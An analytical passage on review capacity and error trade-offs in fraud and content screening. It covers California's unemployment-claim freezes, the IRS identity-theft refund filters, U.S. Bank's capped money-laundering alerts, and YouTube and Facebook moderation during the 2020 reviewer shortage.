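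The system let thieves through, but it also failed closed for many honest claimants. EDD compares each applicant's details with federal Social Security records and the state's driver records. A small mismatch, such as a middle initial in place of a full middle name, can send a claim to staff. About 40% of applications went to manual processing. In September 2020, a team appointed by the governor concluded that this was more than EDD could handle, and that EDD's anti-fraud measures delayed everyone without preventing fraud. The team recommended a two-week pause on new claims so that staff could work through the backlog.

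Claimants who had to prove their identity on paper depended on a mailroom that had stopped working. Each field office held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. EDD still disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, for failure to respond to its requests. In most of these cases, the claimant either had not sent identity documents or had sent them but EDD did not process them in time.

About 200,000 of the disqualified workers appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78% of those appeals. People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so the other 3.2 million claims probably included a smaller share of mistakes. But the successful appeals alone amount to about 156,000 claims.

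### Clearing a frozen claim

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired a fraud consultant to screen nearly 10 million claims from the pandemic. The consultant flagged 1.1 million of them, and EDD stopped the payments without telling the claimants in advance. These correlated escalations were unusual because the agency itself caused them by running the screening.

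To restart their payments, claimants had to prove their identity through a new verification service, and EDD would close the accounts of those who didn't. This moved much of the work from EDD's staff to the claimants, which was sensible because the department couldn't keep up with its mail. The procedure worked for people who could complete it by themselves, but anyone who couldn't, or whose claim had a different problem, had to reach an employee.

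In a companion audit, the California State Auditor (2021) found that EDD's call centre answered less than 1% of calls at the beginning of the 2020 surge. EDD quadrupled the available staff to more than 5,600, but the share of calls answered rose only marginally, and the new staff often could not help the callers they reached. Adding employees does little for review capacity if they lack the training or authority to settle cases.

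More than 600,000 of the 1.1 million frozen claims, or about 55%, proved legitimate. These claimants went without payments for several weeks while they verified their identities. The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that EDD should have notified them and given them 30 days to verify before it stopped paying.

The California State Auditor describes a freeze of 344,000 bank accounts. This count is separate from the 1.1 million claims, though the two may overlap. EDD directed Bank of America to freeze the accounts but had no plan for helping legitimate claimants, and was slow to accept responsibility. The auditor recommended that EDD obtain a complete list of the frozen accounts from the bank and build a central tool for tracking them. Without such a list, an agency does not know how large its backlog is and cannot prioritize the people who have waited longest.

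### Refunds and the IRS identity filters

A thief who has someone's Social Security number can file a tax return in that person's name and collect a refund. The IRS therefore screens returns before it pays refunds. It used 76 identity-theft filters in the 2025 filing season, according to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the agency.

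When a filter selects a return, the IRS first tries to confirm it from data it already has. If that fails, it sends the taxpayer a letter explaining how to prove their identity, which may be online, by phone or at an office. The IRS holds the refund until the taxpayer does so. It does not contact the taxpayer again, so someone who misses the letter learns of the hold only by asking about the missing money.

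The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) gives the results for the first three and a half months of 2025 and 2026. The Advocate, Erin Collins, heads an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers and reports to Congress without the agency's prior review.

| January to mid-April | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns selected by the filters | 2.3 million | 2.6 million |
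| Released after the taxpayer verified | 737,000 | 887,000 |
| Released without the taxpayer's help | 24,000 | 269,000 |
| Confirmed identity theft | 68,000 | 59,000 |
| Refunds stopped as possibly improper | $624 million | $565 million |

In 2026, the IRS released about 20 returns for each theft it confirmed. More than half of the selected returns were still undecided in April, so that ratio is not the final error rate. TIGTA tracked returns from earlier years for longer and found that 52% of those selected in 2024 were legitimate, down from 55% in 2023 and an average of 59% from 2018 to 2022.

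TIGTA also points out that the 2.4 million legitimate returns selected in 2024 were only 1.4% of all returns filed. That is an ordinary taxpayer's risk of being wrongly selected, whereas the larger percentage is the share of selected returns that were legitimate. The two differ so much because honest taxpayers vastly outnumber thieves, and the same imbalance exists with flagged card payments.

The IRS can catch more fraud by widening a filter, but the added cases are usually less likely to be fraudulent. In 2024, it changed its filters to include a group of returns that some filters had previously excluded. Selections from this group rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%. About 114,000 of the 185,000 additional selections, or 62%, were therefore legitimate. What matters in deciding whether to widen a filter is the error rate among the added selections,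 which the 50% average understates.

Better information can reduce the number of doubtful cases without letting more fraud through. The most encouraging change in the table is the elevenfold increase in returns the IRS released without involving the taxpayer. The IRS could settle more returns this way if it received outside records sooner. Payers of pensions and retirement income have until 31 March to report them, and in the 2024 season the IRS lacked the matching report for 75% of the returns that listed such income. TIGTA recommended an earlier deadline, and the IRS agreed.

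### One answered call in five

Taxpayers made 2.4 million calls to the identity verification line during the 2026 season, and employees answered 459,000, or 19%. Callers who got through waited an average of 20 minutes. That average leaves out everyone who gave up, so it makes the service look better than it was.

The number of calls overstates the number of people who needed help, because people often call again when no one answers. If every caller had kept trying until someone answered, 459,000 people would have made all 2.4 million calls. If each attempt had a 19% chance of success, about one caller in three would still not have got through after five attempts. Unanswered calls add to the load on the line and make the next attempt harder.

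IRS management told TIGTA that most taxpayers verify online, which keeps them out of the telephone queue. People who can't use the online service have fewer alternatives than before. The number of fully staffed walk-in centres fell from 102 to 42 in a year, and the IRS workforce shrank by 27% between the start of 2025 and the start of the 2026 filing season.

The poor telephone service was partly a deliberate choice. Many IRS employees answer calls and also handle letters and account problems. The National Taxpayer Advocate had recommended moving more of their time to paperwork because, when the agency aimed for very good telephone service, they spent up to 34% of their time waiting for calls. In the 2023 season, this idle time came to nearly 1.3 million hours, enough to close more than 1.5 million cases.

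She calls those hours wasted, but short waits require some idle time, as the queueing formulas for review teams show. Letters can wait longer than callers can, so staff can fill every hour with them. Ideally, employees would process letters whenever no one is calling, but she reports that the IRS can't switch them back and forth smoothly. With the existing staff, shortening one queue therefore lengthens the other. The choice in 2026 hurt taxpayers who included people calling to release refunds that the IRS had stopped.

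### How long the money is late

After a taxpayer verified their identity, the IRS took an average of 13 days to post the return in 2023 and 2024. TIGTA did not measure how long taxpayers took to receive the letter, understand it and get through the check. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), Collins's office, said that the IRS typically takes several months to resolve flagged returns. Both figures can be right if most of the delay comes before verification.

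After a taxpayer passes the identity check, the IRS may still hold the refund under another set of filters, which look for false claims about income or tax withheld. These filters selected 218,000 returns between January and mid-April 2026, and by then the agency had cleared 28% of them, compared with 42% at the same point in 2025.

The National Taxpayer Advocate also reports that 1.1 million taxpayers received late refunds in the 2026 season, after waiting about five and a half weeks on average. These figures cover all processing delays, not just identity checks. They exclude people who were still waiting when she collected the data, who may have had the longest waits.

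Taxpayers wait longest when a thief has already filed a return in their name. The IRS rejects the real taxpayer's return as a duplicate, and the victim has to submit an affidavit and a paper return. The IRS pays no refund until a specialist has resolved the case, which took an average of 676 days in fiscal year 2024, 630 in 2025 and 600 in 2026 up to April. More than 500,000 victims are waiting. If each later return runs into the same problem, a typical victim could miss two annual refunds before getting the first one.

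The wait has fallen from 676 to 600 days, but it is still longer than the already poor 2023 figure, which the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) put at about 19 months, or roughly 580 days. In February 2026, the unit that handles these cases had the equivalent of 1,321 full-time employees, but they spent 15% of their hours during the filing season answering telephones. Returning that time to casework would increase the hours available for victims by about 18%, but would leave even more callers without an answer.

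### Money that does not come back

The main argument for holding a payment is that the agency can still pay late, but it seldom recovers money paid to a thief. Accounting Today's *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* reports a version of this argument from TIGTA, which said the IRS would have to stop improper refunds during processing to prevent financial loss. The argument is strongest for stolen identities, because the person named on the claim never had the money and the agency may not know who did.

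California's regular benefit averages about $330 a week. If all the claims the state froze were drawing that amount, each week of the freeze withheld $198 million from the 600,000 legitimate claimants and $165 million from the other 500,000. The legitimate claimants would get their money later, but a thief who had been paid would probably have kept it. If all the other claims were fraudulent and the state could recover nothing, the freeze was worthwhile as long as delaying a dollar for several weeks did less than 83 cents' worth of harm. Most delays probably do less harm than that, but one that causes a family to lose its home does more.

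The result depends heavily on how many of the 500,000 were fraudulent. The Legislative Analyst's Office gives reasons why an honest person might never respond to EDD. Some had already used up their benefits, and others may have given up after trying to send documents. If only one in five was a thief, the break-even harm falls to about 17 cents per dollar. If the state could also recover half of what it paid the thieves, it falls to about 8 cents.

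Under the same assumptions, paying 500,000 thieves during the 30 days' notice that the Office recommends would cost about $700 million, or roughly $1,200 for each legitimate claimant spared an interruption. That is more than three weeks of benefits per person, so EDD had a serious reason not to give notice. If one in five was a thief, the cost per legitimate claimant would be about $240, and notice would be much easier to justify. EDD could also have given notice only to groups in which the screening had found little sign of fraud, if the consultant's results allowed it to identify those groups.

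The IRS defended its filters to TIGTA on different grounds and gave no recovery rate. Its Taxpayer Services Division conceded that verification can be a burden, but said that having a fraudulent return posted to one's account is worse, because victims' cases were taking about 18 months to resolve. This is clearly true for any one person, but the filters impose the lighter burden on many people to spare a smaller number the heavier one.

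In 2024, the filters selected 2.4 million legitimate returns and led to the confirmation of 185,000 thefts, or about 13 legitimate returns for each confirmed theft. Assuming each theft would otherwise have made the victim wait 18 months, the filters reduced total waiting time only if legitimate taxpayers lost less than about six weeks each. A hold that ends 13 days after a prompt online verification is well within that limit, but one that lasts several months exceeds it.

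This calculation may understate the filters' benefit, because it counts only confirmed thefts. Another 1.8 million selected returns were not confirmed as either theft or legitimate. Many are probably fraudulent, since a thief has little reason to come forward and fail an identity check. If all of them are fraudulent, the break-even delay rises from six weeks to about 15 months, and the filters are clearly a success. What happened to the people who never answered is therefore the most important unknown in both agencies' records.

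The IRS's comparison is also somewhat circular, because the victims' 18-month wait is largely due to the agency's own backlog. If the IRS resolved those cases in two months, a missed theft would harm the victim less, and the case for stopping so many legitimate refunds would rest mainly on the money saved.

### Who counts the fraud and who counts the delay

TIGTA reports that the filters protected $4.2 billion of revenue in 2024 and $2.8 billion in 2025 up to November. Its audit gives no comparable total for the cost of delay, but a rough estimate is possible for 2024. The 2.4 million legitimate returns represent about $6.8 billion at that season's average refund of $2,850. Delaying this sum by six weeks costs about $39 million at 5% annual interest, which is less than 1% of the revenue protected in 2024.

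Interest of 5% a year would roughly compensate someone who had planned to leave the refund in a savings account. It is far too low for people who need the money for rent, groceries or medical bills, and the National Taxpayer Advocate writes that those who fall outside automated processing are often the least able to absorb a delay. A late fee or a high-interest loan can cost them much more than 5% a year. Because households bear these costs and the IRS's accounts leave them out, the agency can report the full benefit of a hold but almost none of its cost.

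In California, the way EDD counted fraud made the hold look even better. EDD classified a state claim as fraudulent if the claimant did not confirm their identity when asked, so an honest claimant who gave up was counted as a detected fraud. EDD suspected $1.3 billion of fraud in the state's own programme, but the Legislative Analyst's Office cites an alternative estimate as low as $100 million. Koury (2021) reported in *EDD failed to implement anti-fraud measures until it was too late* that EDD put total fraud at up to $31 billion in January 2021. The administration later estimated about $20 billion.

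A 2020 law required EDD to tell the legislature how many workers it had found ineligible, and the department reported 705,000. It left out the 3.4 million claims it had disqualified on procedural grounds, explaining that it took "found ineligible" to refer only to the eligibility rules. The legislature therefore did not know the scale of the refusals at a time when the department could not process its mail.

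Officials also told the Los Angeles Times that tougher security had stopped tens of billions of dollars in fraudulent claims. If so, the benefit far exceeded any plausible estimate of what the freeze cost. But the California State Auditor found that EDD did not reliably track suspicious claims and their outcomes, so EDD could not tell how well its fraud tools worked. The department accepted all seven of the auditor's fraud recommendations.

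The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the emphasis on fraud comes from the way California funds the programme. Employers pay for benefits through a payroll tax that rises when their former workers claim, so they have a reason to want fewer claims. The federal government pays most of the administrative costs and presses the state to avoid errors. Unemployed workers have no similar influence over EDD. Appeals overturned more than half of EDD's decisions to deny or limit benefits between 2019 and 2021, compared with less than a quarter in other states, which fits this explanation. But poor technology and staff training could produce the same pattern, and the Office names both as possible contributors.

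## U.S. Bank's limits on money-laundering alerts

A review team can also stay within its capacity if the software sends it fewer cases. U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, handled its money-laundering alerts this way from at least 2009 until 2014. It had about 30 investigators and limited the alerts to roughly what they could manage. Payments still went through, so customers had no reason to complain, and the investigators did not see the accounts the limit excluded. In February 2018, the bank's parent company announced that it would pay $613 million to settle with four federal authorities (U.S. Bancorp, 2018).

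### From a payment to a report

The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The duty covers transactions of $5,000 or more if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, or if the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. A bank normally has 30 days after detecting the activity to file a *suspicious activity report*. Police use these reports to open investigations and find accomplices they did not know about, but a report is not proof of a crime.

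U.S. Bank found most of its suspicious accounts with a commercial program called SearchSpace. The *Complaint* (2018), which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York filed on behalf of the Treasury, describes how the program worked. Once a month, a tool called Security Blanket scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. It added up the scores for each account or customer and raised an alert on those with the highest totals. A second tool ran 22 rules, called Queries, that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity. An investigator then examined the account behind each alert and decided whether the bank should file a report.

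This kind of monitoring covers payments that have already gone through, so a review can lead to a report or the closure of an account but does not stop the original transaction. If nobody reviews the account, the customer keeps using it and the police receive no report. The system therefore fails open, and the failure is silent because an unexamined account looks the same as one that an investigator cleared.

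### A fixed number of alerts

When U.S. Bank installed SearchSpace in 2004, it followed the vendor's recommendation to fix the number of Security Blanket alerts per month, rather than review every account that scored above a chosen level of risk. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Statement of Facts*, which U.S. Bancorp accepted as accurate, U.S. Bank cut the monthly number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

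When the number of alerts is fixed, an account's chance of review depends on how suspicious the other accounts are. Suppose 600 accounts warrant review in an ordinary month and the limit is 500. The software drops the 100 with the lowest scores. If a criminal group then opens 400 accounts with higher scores, 1,000 accounts warrant review and 500 go unreviewed, including many that an investigator would have examined a month earlier. The team receives 500 alerts in both months, so correlated escalations, which left Waymo's cars waiting in the road, would not lengthen this queue.

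The bank justified most of the cuts by saying that Queries were better at finding suspicious activity and deserved more of the investigators' time. This would have been a sensible use of a small team if the bank had not also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts. For several Queries about wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013, the wire report listed more than 57,000 customers, some possibly more than once, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

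Another rule prevented a Query from raising an alert on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a review of three Queries found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The U.S. Attorney's Office put the number for 2013 at up to 6,000.

U.S. Bank's monitoring software, SearchSpace, did not cover Western Union transfers by people who were not customers of the bank, although the bank regarded the Western Union service as one of its riskiest. Branches handled 1.1 million of these transfers in 2012, worth $582 million, for customers and non-customers combined, and about half came from non-customers. Branch employees referred suspicious transfers to the money-laundering team, but the team did not investigate these referrals until June 2013.

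### A queue that looked healthy

A cap on alerts controls utilisation by fixing the number of cases that arrive. A capped team therefore looks well run to a manager who watches only the backlog and the waiting time, however much suspicious activity the cap excludes. The excluded cases are also unlikely to prompt complaints. People whose benefits are frozen telephone the agency, and a taxi stopped at a crossing blocks the traffic behind it. But a money launderer whose account escapes review has good reason not to report it, and the victims of the underlying crime usually don't know which bank held the money.

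The caps did not always keep the queue short. In January 2013, the employee who managed SearchSpace reported that the number of outstanding alerts had grown significantly since November. The backlog would have been much larger if the bank had set its alert thresholds according to risk.

On 1 December 2009, the officer in charge of the bank's anti-money-laundering programme warned his superior, the chief compliance officer, in writing that the team was "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. He projected 47% more suspicious activity reports in 2009 than in 2007, 123% more inquiries from law enforcement and 160% more recommendations to close accounts, while staffing had risen by 15.6%. He got no answer, so he wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

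The bank also considered staff capacity when deciding which new kinds of alert to introduce. In July 2010, employees proposed a database that would flag customers named in subpoenas and other legal demands, which they expected to produce 340 alerts a month. The same officer replied that this was not practical until he had the staff to work on them. A grand jury subpoena is a much stronger reason to examine an account than an unusual payment, so a bank that ranked its alerts by risk would probably have put these alerts near the top.

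### Testing just below the limit

The bank had a way to measure what it was missing. In *below-threshold sampling*, investigators review a few of the cases that fell just short of an alert, as if the software had raised one. If almost none of them leads to a report, the limit is missing little. If many do, the limit is too strict and is excluding cases worth investigating. The backlog can't reveal this because those cases never entered the queue.

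U.S. Bank ran such tests on several Queries from at least 2007. The programme's head reported in his 2009 memo that 17 of 47 sampled items had led to a suspicious activity report. He gave this as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. If the items were chosen at random, the true rate was probably between 24% and 50%. He warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should review more alerts.

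Later results were worse. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests told him that over the past year, the average share of cases just outside the limit that deserved a report had ranged from 30% to 80% for the four Queries tested. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50% for the same period, which is compatible with that range if the 30% and the 80% belong to different Queries.

Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators. In April 2012, the bank stopped testing below the thresholds. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the customers found this way would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted to a colleague that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed. The argument also did not account for the delay in reviewing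 those who did. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the bank stopped mainly because of the high rates the testing had found, which it did not have the staff to act on. The colleague left that reason out of the minutes, partly because he knew the bank's regulator might read them.

A new head of the programme arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed number of Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced it with fixed score cutoffs, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly number then ranged from 380 to 610. This was a small improvement because the number of alerts could now rise when there was more suspicious activity, but staffing still determined the cutoffs. The caps on Queries stayed until 2014.

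Below-threshold sampling takes little review time, because a random sample of 100 cases measures a true rate of 30% to within about nine percentage points. But it works only near the threshold, and only for activity that the software scores. To find launderers whom the software rates as harmless, a bank would have to sample from all its accounts. If one account in 1,000 were involved in laundering, a sample of 1,000 would contain one on average, so learning anything useful would take far more review time. U.S. Bank would also have needed a separate sample to test the unmonitored Western Union transfers.

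### What the bank had missed

In 2014, the bank's chief risk officer hired outside lawyers to investigate in response to questions from the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A consultant sampled accounts that had fallen below the caps. Under a 2015 OCC order, the bank then reviewed old transactions again, mostly from the six months before it corrected each fault.

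| Cases reviewed | Number | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's tests below the Query caps, to October 2009 | 47 | 17 reports | 36% |
| Consultant's sample below the Query caps, 2013 | 68 | 26 without a reasonable explanation | 38% |
| Consultant's sample below the Security Blanket limit | 97 | 21 without a reasonable explanation | 22% |
| Later review of old transactions | 24,179 | 2,121 reports | 9% |

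The rate in the last row is probably so much lower because the later review reached well beyond the cases closest to the old limits, and reports become rarer further below them. That review also included Western Union transfers and high-risk customers. The 50% average comes from cases just below the limits, so multiplying it by the total number of excluded cases would greatly overestimate how many suspicious ones were missed.

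The 2,121 late reports covered about $719 million in transactions. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of them to suppressed alerts, but 541 of those came from a review of activity in late 2015 and early 2016, after the caps had ended. The other 987, on transactions worth over $220 million, are a safer measure of the reports missed because of the caps in roughly six months. At the same rate over five years, the total would be close to 10,000. This estimate is rough because the bank was smaller in the earlier years and did not go back to review them.

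The number of crimes these reports would have helped solve is unknown. FinCEN describes the activity as potentially criminal. The law required the bank to report it on time, on suspicion alone, so the missing reports were violations whether or not the police would have used them.

The staff needed to review the alerts would have cost far less than the eventual $613 million penalty. If each of the 24,179 alerts took two hours, reviewing them within six months would have required about 48 more investigators. The bank had 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. At $100,000 a year each, the extra investigators would have cost $4.8 million a year, or $24 million over five years. Even if the true cost was several times higher, it would have been far below the penalty, so the saving made financial sense only if the bank did not expect to be caught.

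### The penalties and the concealment

The agencies credited some payments to one another, so their announced penalties add up to more than the bank paid. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* gives the federal prosecutors' penalty as $528 million, which includes a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million fine that the OCC (2018) had imposed. FinCEN assessed $185 million but accepted $70 million on top of the payment to prosecutors. The Federal Reserve's $15 million fine, reported in BankersOnline's *U.S. Bancorp pays $15M for BSA/AML failures*, brings the total to $613 million. The prosecutors charged U.S. Bancorp with two felonies and agreed to seek dismissal after two years if it complied with the settlement.

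The bank also admitted that it had failed to report in time a customer, Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal payday lending business. An investigator reviewed his accounts in 2011 and told supervisors that he "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed some of the accounts but left others open, took in another $176 million and filed no report. More review capacity would not have prevented this, because a person had already examined the accounts and reached the right conclusion, but the bank did not fully act on it.

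Officials made the bank's position worse by concealing information about the alert limits. The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned them against fitting monitoring to staff size. In 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents that listed monthly alert targets and some test results, but officials did not disclose that staffing determined the limits, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. In 2013, the chief compliance officer deleted references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The OCC also penalised a former officer, LaFontaine. According to BankersOnline's *OCC penalizes former U.S. Bank officer*, the OCC found that he had known of the critical staff shortage since 2009 and had not told his superiors.

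### Most alerts lead nowhere

Banks can reasonably object to reviewing everything their software can flag. PCBB's *BID Daily Newsletter* (2018), which is written for bankers, cites research that more than 90% of these alerts are false. The newsletter is a weak source for an industry-wide figure, but U.S. Bank's own review of old transactions is consistent with it, as 91% of the additional alerts did not lead to a report. Every bank has to limit how many alerts it reviews, and if the scores are good at identifying suspicious activity, reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first is the best use of a fixed team.

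The evidence on Security Blanket gives the bank's original reasoning some support. The consultant estimated that raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 alerts a month would have produced 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008. If the lower limit applied throughout those 33 months, investigators would have reviewed 16,500 more alerts, or about 29 for each additional report. Moving investigators from that work to Queries that produced a report from every second or third case would have been an improvement. This does not justify capping the Queries as well, and the bank's own tests showed how much it was missing by doing so.

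The authorities objected to alert limits based on the number of staff, though they did not demand unlimited review. FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered such caps reckless. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2015) required statistically valid methods for checking the thresholds and enough staff to investigate the alerts. The bank would therefore first decide what level of risk deserves a review, then hire enough people to do it. Some models of review queues justify raising the threshold when reviewers are overloaded, but a bank that relied on one would still have to measure the suspicious activity it missed as a result and tell its regulator.

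FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the manual for US bank examiners, similarly tells them to check that a monitoring system uses reasonable filtering criteria and that someone independent has verified the programming. U.S. Bank had the manager of SearchSpace write the validation himself and a colleague sign it. FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning* adds that the agencies set no quotas for suspicious activity reports and that examiners should not criticise a bank just for filing fewer than its peers. This protects banks with honest customers, but it also means that examiners cannot identify a cap from a low number of reports alone.

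### The 2025 guidance

In October 2025, federal regulators issued guidance intended to reduce work they considered less useful. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains that a bank need not review a customer again just because it has filed a report on them. This removes some repeat work but is narrower than U.S. Bank's 90-day rule, which blocked new alerts whatever the account did next. According to the Federal Reserve's copy, the guidance does not restrict suitably tailored automated monitoring. In the same year, the OCC told examiners in its *Community Bank BSA/AML Examination Procedures* (2025) to match their scrutiny to each community bank's risk.

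The October guidance says that the extent of a bank's monitoring should match its money-laundering risk, given its products, locations and customers, and does not list staff numbers as a factor. A bank may therefore review few accounts because its risk is low, but not because it has too few investigators. An examiner can't tell which reason applies from the number of alerts alone. U.S. Bank's 380 to 610 alerts a month in 2013 came from a score threshold that looked like a judgement about risk, and a sample from below the threshold was needed to show what the alerts had missed.

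## YouTube and Facebook when their moderators were sent home in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent content moderators home because of the pandemic and lost much of their review capacity within days, while people kept posting. This was a natural experiment, because an outside event changed one part of each system and allowed results before and after to be compared. Both companies relied more on software, with different results. YouTube removed almost twice as many videos as in the previous quarter and put back four times as many after appeals. Instagram, which Facebook owned, acted on 79% fewer posts under its rules on suicide and self-injury.

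### YouTube's decision to remove too much

YouTube's software normally flags videos that may break the rules and sends them to human reviewers, who clear millions each quarter. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* describes two options the company saw when it had fewer reviewers. The company could flag only as many videos as the remaining staff could check, which would keep decisions accurate but leave more harmful videos online, much as U.S. Bank's cap on alerts left suspicious accounts unexamined. Or it could let the software remove videos that nobody had checked, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube chose the second option.

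This system fails closed if the action is keeping a video online. YouTube favoured removal most strongly for violent extremism and child safety, where it knowingly accepted lower accuracy and removed more than three times as many videos as in the previous quarter. Some of the removed videos were dares and challenges that people had posted innocently. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) lists child safety as the most common reason for removal, with 3.8 million videos, ahead of spam with 3.2 million.

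YouTube also made wrong removals less damaging. It decided not to issue a strike, a penalty that counts towards closing a channel, for a video that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules.

### What the appeals show

Creators who thought YouTube had made a mistake could appeal to a human reviewer. Tubefilter (2020) gives the figures for late 2019, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives those for appeals in 2020.

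| YouTube | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 22% | 25% | 50% |

YouTube's video removals rose from 6.1 million to 11.4 million, an increase of 87%, though YouTube wrote that they had more than doubled. Appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000. If the videos that YouTube would have removed anyway led to the same number of appeals and reinstatements as before, about three-quarters of the additional appeals succeeded. The additional removals were therefore probably much less accurate than the overall appeal success rate of 50% suggests.

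The reinstated videos include only the mistakes that creators challenged. Creators appealed less than 3% of removals and, as with California's benefit appeals, these were probably the stronger cases, so they don't show that half of all removals were mistakes. But if even one million of the removed videos were harmless, appeals corrected only about one mistake in six.

Appeals also depended on reviewers, and in March YouTube had warned that appeals would take longer, according to the announcement reprinted in Techdirt's *YouTube Warns That, Thanks To Covid-19, It's Handing Over More Content Moderation*. It later assigned extra staff to appeals, which was a good use of scarce time. At six minutes a video, checking all 11.4 million removals would have taken 1.14 million hours, while checking the 325,000 appeals would have taken 32,500 hours. Reviewing only contested removals is a form of load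 shedding, but it relies on creators to notice mistakes and object.

In September 2020, YouTube began bringing back more human reviewers. Tubefilter reported that Neal Mohan, the company's chief product officer, had acknowledged to the Financial Times that its automated systems had been less precise than people.

### Suicide and child exploitation content on Facebook and Instagram

Facebook also wanted its software to do more, but it depended on people to review some of the most harmful content. Guy Rosen, the company's head of integrity, said in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that moderators could not easily review very graphic material at home with their families around. Facebook gave some of the work on child safety and suicide to full-time employees, as Adweek reported, and brought a small number of contract workers who volunteered back to its offices.

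It also used software to rank posts for review by how severe they appeared to be and how many people were seeing them, whether users had reported them or software had detected them. Live videos and posts suggesting an imminent suicide went near the top.

The next table shows how many pieces of content the company acted on in 2020, usually by removing them or covering them with a warning. The first-half figures come mainly from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*, and the third-quarter figures come from Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

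| Content acted on | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
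| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) attributed the falls in the first two rows of the table to the shortage of reviewers. Facebook's own suicide and self-injury figure also fell, from 1.7 million to 911,000. The system failed open if a harmful post stayed up because nobody was available to judge it.

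Losing reviewers can reduce removals by more than the number of cases those reviewers would have handled. Rosen said on the press call that software applies one reviewer's decision to many similar or identical posts. If a moderator never sees the first image, the software may also miss the copies. This could help explain why Instagram's figure for suicide-related content fell by 79%, although Facebook didn't say how much review capacity it had lost. Rosen said that by August most reviewers were working again from home, but they could still review only some kinds of content there.

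### Different harms and different tools

YouTube chose which mistakes to risk based on the type of harm. It judged that leaving up a video that endangered a child was worse than removing a harmless one, which it could put back later. That reasoning is convincing for a video that might spread widely, especially since creators could appeal and usually received no strike.

Facebook's results depended at least as much on what its software could do. Instagram acted on half as much child exploitation content as before, while Facebook acted on more than twice as much hate speech, though few people would consider child exploitation less serious. YouTube's child safety removals rose steeply as Instagram's fell. The two categories are similar but not the same, because YouTube's included dangerous challenges, but the contrast shows that a company cannot choose to fail closed if its software can't recognise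 what to block.

Removing every doubtful post about suicide would also have done harm, because some people who write about self-harm are asking for help. Facebook could not repair that harm by restoring the post a week later. It also could not undo the harm if it left up a post encouraging suicide and someone in danger saw it. It is better to reserve reviewers for such posts, which Facebook tried to do, though with too few people.

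Moderators who signed an open letter in November 2020 complained that Facebook's filter had removed important speech while "risky content, like self-harm, stayed up" (Michigan Public, 2020). The letter does not measure how often either mistake occurred.

### Facebook's missing appeals

Facebook responded to the shortage of reviewers by largely suspending appeals. Users could still say they disagreed with a decision, but the company warned them it probably wouldn't review the content again. Its staff looked at the disagreements in aggregate and restored posts when they found a problem. According to EFF, a digital rights group, appeals on Instagram fell to zero in the second quarter, and Facebook had very few.

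In the first quarter, Instagram restored 16,200 posts that it had removed as child nudity or exploitation. In the second quarter, it removed about half as many posts for that reason and restored ten. At the first quarter's rate, it would have restored about 7,800. If the removals were no more accurate than before, thousands of people did not get their posts back because the company was not reviewing appeals.

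In the second quarter, Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content, while Instagram restored only 70. None of Facebook's restorations followed an appeal, so EFF is less convincing when it attributes the difference to Facebook's users being able to appeal. More likely, the software had repeated one mistake across many posts and staff later reversed it in bulk. Looking at disagreements in aggregate can reveal such a mistake, but is much less useful to a person whose post was the only one affected.

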